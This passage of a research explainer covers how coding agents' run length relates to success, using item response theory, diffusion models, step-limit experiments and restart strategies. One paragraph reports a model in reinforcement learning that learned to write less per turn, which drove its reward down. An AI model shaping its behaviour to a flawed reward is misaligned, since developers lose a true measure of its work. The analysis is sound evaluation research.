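Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same shape as the logistic curve in the 2PL. T is the number of reasoning tokens, ω is the question's length intensity, and φ determines how strongly lengths on that question depend on speed. Ability and speed are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and each has a standard deviation of 1.

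Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics problems: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). They tested each model with two prompts, one of which included a worked example, and treated each model-prompt pair as a separate test-taker. They excluded pairs that answered nothing correctly, which left 138. Some of these pairs share a model, so ρ is less certain than it would be with 138 independent models.

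The correlation was strongly negative on all four benchmarks, so more capable models tended to write longer reasoning. It was weakest on MATH500, the easiest set, and became stronger as the questions got harder. Xu and colleagues set the correlation to −0.8 in the simulations they designed to resemble their data.

The choice of models probably explains much of this. They include GPT-2 and Llama 2 as well as smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, whose training encouraged long reasoning. A comparison among recent reasoning models alone might give a much weaker correlation. Xu and colleagues also applied a mild repetition penalty, because some models otherwise repeated themselves until they reached the output limit of 10,240 tokens. The penalty presumably removed some very long failures. Coding agents can produce such failures by repeatedly retrying a broken command, so ρ could be weaker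 for them, or even positive.

Across the first three benchmarks, harder questions had longer baseline reasoning and higher discrimination, but neither trend continued on AIME25, the hardest set. Xu and colleagues suggest that AIME25 was too hard for most of these fairly small models, some of which produced no valid reasoning and gave a short, wrong answer. Runs may therefore stop getting longer with difficulty once tasks are far too hard for the agents. There is little sign of this on SWE-bench Verified, where runs on the 55 unsolved tasks were probably slightly longer than average.

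Latency-Response Theory doesn't estimate the correlation that represents the confounder. It treats each question's parameters as fixed unknowns, whereas van der Linden's model gives them a joint distribution. To find the link between difficulty and length, a researcher would have to fit the model and then correlate the estimates of b and ω. Errors in the estimated difficulties would weaken that correlation, which a joint distribution would correct for. For example, if difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and a standard error of 0.76, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.45.

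Xu and colleagues didn't fit their model to coding agents. A version with the joint distribution for tasks would be better for studying run length.

### Should long reasoning raise an ability estimate?

When ρ is negative, long reasoning raises a model's estimated ability. Three models from the Qwen family, compared on AIME25 without a worked example, illustrate the effect:

| Model | Correct answers | Average tokens | Order by plain IRT | Order with length |
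|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

The Instruct version overtakes the Thinking version despite answering one fewer question correctly. Qwen3-32B stays third although it wrote the most tokens, so the adjustment doesn't simply reward length. In general, though, models with longer reasoning move up.

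Xu and colleagues answer the objection that this rewards verbosity by pointing out that ability still means the tendency to answer correctly, since length doesn't appear in the first equation. Length only supplies background information, much as a school's average might help predict a pupil's score. That is reasonable for prediction but harder to defend in a ranking, because it credits a model with what other verbose models tend to achieve. Developers could also climb a leaderboard that used such estimates by padding their models' reasoning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning can be wrong.

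Modelling run length would have only a tiny effect on ability estimates in a large benchmark. In their formula for the precision of θ, length contributes through the term 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1 when ρ is 0 and 2.78 when ρ is −0.8. The difference of 1.78 adds about as much precision as five evenly matched questions with a discrimination of 0.75. Adding five questions to a test of 500 makes hardly any difference, though it matters in a test of 20. In the simulations, the advantage over plain IRT also shrank as the test grew from 20 questions to 200.

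The gain in predictive accuracy looks larger. Xu and colleagues combined the three smaller benchmarks into a set of 100 questions, estimated the question parameters from 100 test-takers, and predicted how the remaining 28 would answer held-out questions. Their model's mean absolute error was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for plain IRT.

But overconfident predictions can score better on this measure. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, predicting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives only 0.30. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more extreme probabilities rather than better information. Each prediction already used about 80 answers from the same test-taker, so the equivalent of five more would be unlikely to cut the error by a third. A correlation much closer to −1 or better estimates of the question parameters could make length more valuable.

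Xu and colleagues also split MATH500 into five sets of 100 questions. They found that ability estimates varied less from set to set when the IRT model included length, with a total variance of 2.01 compared with 2.34 for plain IRT. However, a verbose language model is verbose on every set, so adding length would make the estimates more consistent even if length measured only verbosity.

For coding agents, even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. On TAE-Bench, the more accurate of two models from the same company usually made fewer calls on tasks that both solved. An adjustment based on the mathematics results would penalize such a model for making fewer calls.

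### Dependence that the correlations leave over

Van der Linden's model and Latency-Response Theory both assume that length and success are independent once we know the agent's ability and speed and the task's parameters. In the previous section's terms, γ_R is 0. A good fit to the two published patterns would therefore not be evidence that unusually long runs are harmless, because both models already assume that they are.

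Researchers can test the assumption by checking whether ε still helps to predict success. Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, review several ways to do this. In one, Maria Bolsinova and colleagues divide each leftover log time by its standard deviation and add the result, z, to the response model. In its simplest form, the test is

logit P(pass) = θᵢ − bⱼ + δzᵢⱼ

If the model predicts 40 steps and the run takes 60, the log residual is ln(60/40) = 0.41. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a z of about 1. A δ of −0.3 would then give this run 26% lower odds of passing than a run of the expected length. If δ is clearly different from 0, the independence assumption fails.

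In Bolsinova and colleagues' version, z can change a question's discrimination as well as the overall chance of success. Later versions let δ differ between questions or people, or replace the straight line with a curve. Bolsinova and Jesper Tijmstra also proposed a time model whose parameters can differ between correct and incorrect answers. If the two sets of parameters are equal, there is no leftover dependence.

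Leftover dependence is common in human tests. Van der Linden and Cees Glas found it in 56 of 96 questions in 2010, and Ivailo Partchev and Paul De Boeck reported it in 2012. With only 19 agents, checking for it in each coding task separately would have little power, so a researcher would need to estimate an average δ across tasks, perhaps letting it vary with difficulty.

For a given agent and task, δ is γ_R multiplied by the standard deviation of ε, so this test addresses the same question as the regressions in the previous section. The joint model doesn't need Mundlak's added averages, because it estimates the relationship between difficulty and run length directly. But it requires assumptions about the distributions of ability, speed and length, which conditional logistic regression mostly avoids.

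Some causes of leftover dependence in human tests are less likely with agents. People may speed up as time runs out or slow down as they tire, and *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes extensions of van der Linden's model that let speed change during a test. A coding agent normally starts each task afresh, so a constant speed is more plausible. But δ, like γ_R, would still reflect an agent's own weaknesses.

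Step limits are a more serious problem for agents. A run that reaches a limit of 100 steps might have needed 110 or 300, but the log-normal model would treat it as a completed run of 100 steps. Most such runs fail, so the limit can distort δ even if length and success are otherwise independent.

Survival models can represent unfinished attempts properly, by recording only that each would have taken longer than the limit. *A Latent Space Accumulator Model for Response Time* (Jin, Yun and colleagues, 2022) uses a survival model in which two processes compete, one leading to a correct answer and the other to an incorrect one. Whichever finishes first determines both the answer and the time. The model also places people and questions on a two-dimensional map, where the distance between a person and a question affects the speed of both processes. It can therefore represent someone who is unusually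 slow or fast on certain questions, which van der Linden's model can't. Jin and colleagues applied it to a chess test and a language assessment, not to coding agents.

### A diffusion account of time and success

The models so far describe how time and success are related but don't explain why. Majumdar and Bhaktha propose that a person accumulates evidence while working on a question. The evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly as it drifts toward a(θ − b). If the process ran indefinitely, the probability that the evidence is above zero would converge to the 2PL probability.

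The person answers as soon as the evidence reaches either an upper threshold, for a correct answer, or a lower one, for an incorrect answer. The time taken therefore depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, and on how far the thresholds are from zero. Each question has its own thresholds, so two equally difficult questions can take different amounts of time, as can two coding tasks with the same pass rate.

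The account also implies that the leftover dependence varies with the gap between ability and difficulty. When ability exceeds difficulty, late answers should be more accurate than early ones, because random fluctuations have more influence before the drift has had time to act. When difficulty exceeds ability, the drift is toward the wrong answer, so late answers should be less accurate. For coding agents, γ_R would then be positive on tasks whose difficulty is below the agent's ability and negative on harder tasks. The average coefficient across tasks could therefore be close to zero even if run length was informative on most of them.

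Evidence from human tests is mixed. In mathematics data from PISA 2018, an international school assessment, the diffusion model predicted withheld answers nearly as well as the hierarchical model, but Majumdar and Bhaktha also found places where it failed to describe time and accuracy. Goldhammer and colleagues found that extra time was most favorable for less skilled people and on harder tasks, which points against the diffusion model's prediction. But they compared different people on the same task, while the prediction concerns answers at a fixed ability.

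The model fits less well with what we know about coding agents. It implies that answers take longest when ability and difficulty are about equal, and come sooner when the gap is large in either direction. An agent that finds most tasks too hard should therefore take fewer steps on the hardest ones. Yet all of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents, even the weakest, tended to take more steps on harder tasks. Higher thresholds for hard tasks could explain this, but then the thresholds would account for most of the pattern, rather than the gap between ability and difficulty. Many failed runs also end at a step limit instead of with a wrong answer, which the model doesn't represent.

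### Using past trajectories to choose tasks

A run's trajectory contains more information than its length. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses past trajectories to choose a small set of tasks for testing a new agent. Its method, PTA-IRT, has a language model summarize each past run in four parts: the goal, the code the agent explored, the edits it made, and the path it took. PTA-IRT converts these summaries into numbers and uses them to adjust a task's difficulty and discrimination for each past run while training the item response model.

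The method then selects informative tasks from every level of difficulty, and the new agent attempts only those. The model estimates a single ability from the agent's passes and failures and uses it to predict the agent's score on the whole benchmark. The new agent doesn't have to run the remaining tasks because the method needs trajectories only for training.

Duan and colleagues tested PTA-IRT on SWE-bench Lite, Verified, Pro and the full SWE-bench, using 10% of the tasks in each. Its predicted scores were off by an average of 4.1 percentage points, against 12.6 for the best of seven earlier methods. Its rankings were also closer to the true ones, with a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation) of 0.888, against 0.847 for the best earlier method.

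These comparisons make the method look better than it is, because the earlier methods predict scores less accurately than a random sample would. On the full SWE-bench, the pass rate on a random 10% of the tasks (229) would be off by at most about 2.5 points on average, while PTA-IRT was off by 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a random sample of 50 tasks would be off by at most about 5.4 points on average, and PTA-IRT was off by 4.3. Bulut's adaptive tests, which used only passes and failures, had an average error of 3.2 points with 25 tasks, although he tested different agents.

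The trajectories themselves seem to help modestly. When Duan and colleagues removed the summaries from the task-selection step, the average error rose from 4.1 to 5.4 points and Kendall's τ fell from 0.888 to 0.860. Selecting the most informative tasks without balancing their difficulty increased the average error far more, to 17.6 points.

They also measured the distance between summaries of different agents' runs on the same task, where 0 means that two summaries have the same numerical representation. The average distance was 0.143 between two passed runs, 0.163 between two failed runs, and 0.158 between a passed run and a failed one. A failed run's summary was thus about as close to a passed run's as to another failed run's, so even describing what the agent explored and edited did little to separate passed runs from failed ones.

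## Whether a longer run itself helps or hurts

The models in the last two sections describe which runs tend to pass, but not how the same run would have ended with more or fewer steps. Even a perfect estimate of γ_R, the coefficient of run length with agent and task held fixed, wouldn't show that, because the length of a run depends partly on how well it went.

### Why adjustment can't settle it

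An agent usually stops when it believes it has solved the task, and a limit stops it if it never gets that far. A diagram of these influences would contain the following arrows:

- agent ability and task difficulty → progress during the run
- progress → outcome
- progress → when the agent stops, and so the length of the run
- step limit → the length of the run, and sometimes its outcome

Adjusting for ability and difficulty, by item response theory or any other method, removes only the confounding caused by those two factors. Two runs by the same agent on the same task can still make different progress by luck, and progress confounds the comparison because it affects both length and outcome. Adjusting for progress too wouldn't help, because extra steps can improve the outcome only by allowing more progress, so the adjustment would remove the effect being measured. A developer directly controls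 only the limit on run length.

Suppose an agent attempts one task 80 times with a limit of 60 steps. It has an even chance of finding the fix in every 20 steps and submits as soon as it finds it. On average, 40 runs pass at 20 steps, 20 pass at 40, 10 pass at 60, and the other 10 fail at 60. The passing runs average 31.4 steps, so the failed runs are 91% longer, although the agent and the task are the same in every run. γ_R would be strongly negative even though extra steps help this agent.

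A second agent could produce the same record if it instead misread the issue at the start of 10 of its 80 runs and never recovered.

| Step limit | Passes by the first agent | Passes by the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 (the recorded runs) | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 75 | 70 |

The recorded runs are enough to work out the effect of lowering the limit on run length, provided the agents don't change their behavior in response, but not the effect of raising it.

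Agents that stop too soon can produce the opposite pattern, in which the failed runs are short. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build a whole Python library from a written specification. Qwen3-Thinking declared the work finished in fewer than 100 rounds on 49.0% of the tasks. GPT-5 averaged 78 turns, compared with 182 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 84.5% of the tasks, GPT-5 never declared the work finished, often because it was waiting for a user to reply. Raising a step limit would not help either agent, but a prompt to keep going might.

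### Four runs of every task

Bai and colleagues ran each of their eight models four times on every SWE-bench Verified task, for about 16,000 runs, so runs of the same model on the same task can be compared without adjusting for ability or difficulty. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

They ranked each set of four runs by cost and used a mixed-effects regression to compare success at each rank with success in the cheapest run. If cost and success were unrelated within a task, all four ranks would do equally well. Success instead rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. When they repeated the analysis with output tokens, success declined at the higher ranks. They plot these estimates but don't list the values. A single coefficient such as γ_R would describe this pattern poorly and could be near zero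 even though the cheapest runs did worse than the second cheapest.

The differences are small partly because model-task pairs whose four runs all pass or all fail have the same success rate at every rank. If a quarter of the pairs had mixed outcomes, an overall rise of one percentage point would be a rise of four points among those pairs.

The expensive runs also went back to view and edit the same files far more often than the cheap ones did. Bai and colleagues interpret this as inefficient searching, and some of it surely is. But a longer run has more chances to return to a file it has already opened, so we would expect some increase even in productive runs.

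The cost ranks don't give developers a reason to stop runs at an intermediate cost, because the ranks are known only after all four runs have finished. Nobody watching a single run can tell whether it will be the second cheapest or the most expensive. Giving a cheap run and an expensive one the same number of tokens also wouldn't fix what may have made them fail, such as skipped tests in the cheap run and a wrong first idea in the expensive one.

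### Runs that leave the usual path

If run length explains little about why one run passes and another fails, the agent's actions may explain more. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that agents complete by calling tools in software such as calendars, spreadsheets and code repositories. Each model attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 515 had both a pass and a failure.

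For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Lee measured how much each run's tools overlapped with that list, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match). Within the mixed pairs, the overlap was 0.060 higher for successful runs than for failed runs (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). Adjusting for run length reduced the difference only to 0.053, so length explains little of it.

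In one such failure, GLM-4.6 made the same first five choices as in an attempt that passed the task in six steps, then switched to a tool for fetching web pages and made 32 more unusual calls without ever writing the required file. The failed run was much longer because it had already gone wrong. Stopping it earlier would have saved money without solving the task.

Lee argues that the link between overlap and success is causal, because the three runs differ only by random sampling. Random sampling makes the runs comparable at the start, but it doesn't assign unusual tool calls at random. An unexpected error could push an agent toward unusual tools and also make it fail. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs might cause both, and proposes an experiment that would split runs partway through and steer one branch back to the usual tools.

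The benefit of restarting is similarly untested. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate assumes that the new runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. But a new run is another random draw, and runs in the 515 mixed pairs passed 49.4% of the time. At that rate, restarting would raise the success rate by about half as much.

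Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, found similar instability on 85 hard tasks in scientific software, with a one-hour limit per attempt. Across 14 agents, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a pass and a failure in three attempts. Failed attempts averaged 48.5 minutes for Qwen, which ran out of time on 37.3% of all its attempts, and 7.7 minutes for Haiku, which never ran out of time. A monitor that flagged long runs would therefore catch many of Qwen's failures but miss most of Haiku's.

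### Experiments that changed the limit

Some researchers have changed the limit on run length, with very different results. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent on five SWE-bench Verified tasks with a limit of 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 completed successfully.

The higher limit may not be the only reason the repeats succeeded. They were new runs, not continuations of the old ones, and the median run took at most 38 turns on each of the five tasks. Many of the repeats may have finished within 60 turns, so restarting under the old limit might have worked too. Either way, the agent was clearly capable of these tasks, since it solved four of the five at least 98% of the time.

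A larger token limit made almost no difference in a joint exercise by government AI testers from eight countries and the European Commission. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two unnamed open models, E and F, on two sets of cybersecurity challenges, with ten attempts at each challenge. On Cybench, the harder set, Model E used all of its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs, but doubling the limit to 5 million hardly changed its success rate. Model F usually stopped long before the limit, and reached it in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs.

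Kimi K3 and Model E both often reached the limit on run length, but Kimi K3 was working on tasks it could nearly always solve, while Model E was mostly working on tasks beyond its ability. The number of runs that reach a limit is therefore a poor guide to how many of them would succeed with a higher limit.

A higher limit also can't help much unless the old one was interrupting useful work. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, scores rose steadily as the limit went from 50 rounds to 200, with little gain beyond that. Most of its agents averaged well over 100 turns without a limit, so a 50-round limit would have stopped them before they had built much of the library. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), where agents carry out data-science projects on a computer, raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%. The paper attributes most failures to errors in planning, reasoning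 and tool use.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) comes closer to the question a developer faces, because it let agents continue after they had used up a budget of 5 million tokens. Some then produced substantially better solutions, and others did not. Several solutions were weak for reasons unrelated to the budget. For example, one agent concluded that its workload contained 49 items when it contained millions, and submitted 49 answers with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

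*SWE-CI* (2026) concludes that additional turns don't compensate for limited ability, because weaker models tended to use all 20 turns while stronger ones finished early. That conclusion needs an experiment like Seah and colleagues' to support it, because the study kept the limit at 20, and weaker models would reach that limit more often whether or not more turns would have helped them.

Lowering the limit on run length saves money but loses some passes. *EET* (2026) tested a method that first limits an agent to the 25th percentile of run lengths on SWE-bench Lite, then allows one extension, to the median. It reduced cost by 41.4% and the resolve rate by 10.7%. If runs on the test tasks were of similar length, about half would normally have gone past the median. The modest loss suggests that many of the stopped runs already contained a working patch, or that the agents worked faster under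 the limit. EET's own method, which uses experience from earlier tasks to decide when to stop, reduced cost by 31.8% and the resolve rate by at most 0.2%.

### Limits simulated from finished runs

Testing several step limits is expensive, so researchers often simulate the lower ones. *SWE-smith* (2025) used one set of runs by SWE-agent-LM-32B with a limit of 75 steps, and assumed that a run that passed at step 50 would have failed under any limit below 50. This assumption is somewhat pessimistic. The agent may have written the correct patch at step 30 and spent the next 20 steps checking it, and some scaffolds would submit that patch when the run reached its limit.

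Most of this agent's failed runs ended at the turn or cost limit, so their average length depended strongly on the limit. This appears to be the agent with the largest gap, 111.9%, in Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison across tasks. If so, a different limit would have changed that figure even with the same agent and tasks.

Simulations also suggest that a step limit that is safe for one agent may be a bad one for another. In *AgentStop* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B in mini-SWE-agent solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and every run that went past 60 steps failed, so a 60-step limit would not have stopped any successful runs. With the same scaffold and tasks from the same benchmark, that limit interrupted 112 of Smékal's runs on tasks that Kimi K3 could usually solve.

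Geng and colleagues used finished runs to calculate the share of tasks each agent had solved by each minute of the hour. After ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 only 25.9%. Fable overtook it at about 31 minutes and finished ahead, by 67.1% to 63.1%. Stopping every run at 20 minutes instead of 60 would have lowered Astra's score by only 2.0 percentage points, but Qwen3.8 Max's by 30.2.

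But these are records of what agents did with an hour available. An agent told it has ten minutes might explore less and submit sooner. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that agents in mini-SWE-agent tended to use their entire budget exploring and submit nothing unless the scaffold told them how many commands they had used. The effect of a limit can therefore depend on whether the agent can tell how close it is, and a simulation from old runs would not capture this.

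Training can also go wrong when it treats a run that reaches the limit as a failed attempt. Geng and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring runs more likely and low-scoring runs less likely. When runs that exhausted the budget scored zero, the model learned to write less at each turn. Its tokens per turn fell by more than a factor of three, more runs hit the turn limit, and its reward collapsed below its starting level. The long runs had included attempts at the hardest repairs, and the penalty discouraged those attempts. The researchers then kept the interrupted runs in the average used for comparison but stopped the model from learning from them directly. Reward on tasks held out from training rose from 0.357 to 0.857 in one set of scientific code and from 0.286 to 0.571 in another.

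### More reasoning and vaguer instructions

Experimenters can also lengthen runs by asking a model to reason more. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), raising reasoning effort from low to high added about a million tokens and increased the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it from high to the maximum added another 0.8 million tokens without a measurable improvement. Even in the change from low to high, 69% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, and 27% went to tasks that changed from failure to success.

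The benefit differs greatly between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models at three levels of effort on 161 general tasks, and counted a task as solved only if the model passed it in all three attempts.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Tasks solved | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 57.8% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 61.5% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 60.2% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 32.3% | 5.9 |
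| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 34.2% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 55.9% | 11.6 |

High effort lengthened both models' runs, but only Gemini gained much from it. Because the experimenter set the effort level, these differences can't be explained by agents running longer when they are already in trouble. But they don't isolate the effect of length, since a model that reasons more may also choose better actions. An agent that took 11.6 steps with little thought at each might do no better than one that took six.

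Runs can also get longer with no visible change in success. In the main part of his experiment, Smékal varied the description of each task from a full specification down to a short account of what the user wants. He tested 12 versions of each of the five tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, with 15 repeats of every combination, for a total of 2,700 runs. Compared with the full specification, the short account raised cost by 29.7% (90% interval 5.1% to 58.7%) and the number of turns in successful runs by 16.4%. The increase in cost ranged from 13% on one task to 115% on another.

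The solve rate was 1.9 percentage points lower with the short description, but the interval runs from 7.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. The agent presumably used the extra turns to find information that the full description would have supplied. Run length is therefore a misleading sign of trouble when developers' descriptions vary in quality. But Kimi K3 solved most of these tasks nearly every time, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where a vague description might cause failure.

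### What a developer can do with run length

A run's length is most useful when compared with the same agent's earlier runs on similar tasks. If 95% of an agent's successful Django fixes took fewer than 55 steps, a run that reaches 70 deserves attention. The same number of steps might be routine for another agent, or for this one on numerical code. A change of model, scaffold or reasoning effort makes the old comparison unreliable, and a change in how people write the task descriptions may do the same.

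A run-length limit based on human difficulty ratings would cut off some ordinary runs on tasks rated easy. In Bai and colleagues' data, the ratings correlated only modestly with token use (Kendall's τ = 0.32), and 6.7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

A task can still be solved after an unusually long run if a stronger model takes over. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) used a time limit to decide when a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, should hand a task to a larger one, GLM-4.7, which started again from scratch. In a simulation based on finished runs, this used 16.4% less computing time than giving every task to the larger model, without reducing the number solved. Choosing the model in advance from human difficulty ratings saved only slightly more, 17.9%,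 although better estimates of difficulty might widen that gap. A time limit does less harm here than it would without a handoff, because the larger model then attempts the interrupted tasks. However, those tasks take longer because they have to run twice.

A developer can test whether to stop, restart or continue a long run. Suppose 100 runs reach 60 steps without finishing. A random half continue for up to 40 more steps, and the other half start again on the same tasks. If 10 of the continued runs pass after a total of 1,600 additional steps, continuing takes 160 steps per pass. If 15 of the restarted runs pass after a total of 2,000 steps, restarting takes about 133. Restarting would then look slightly better for that agent and those tasks, but 50 runs in each group are too few to be confident about such a small difference.
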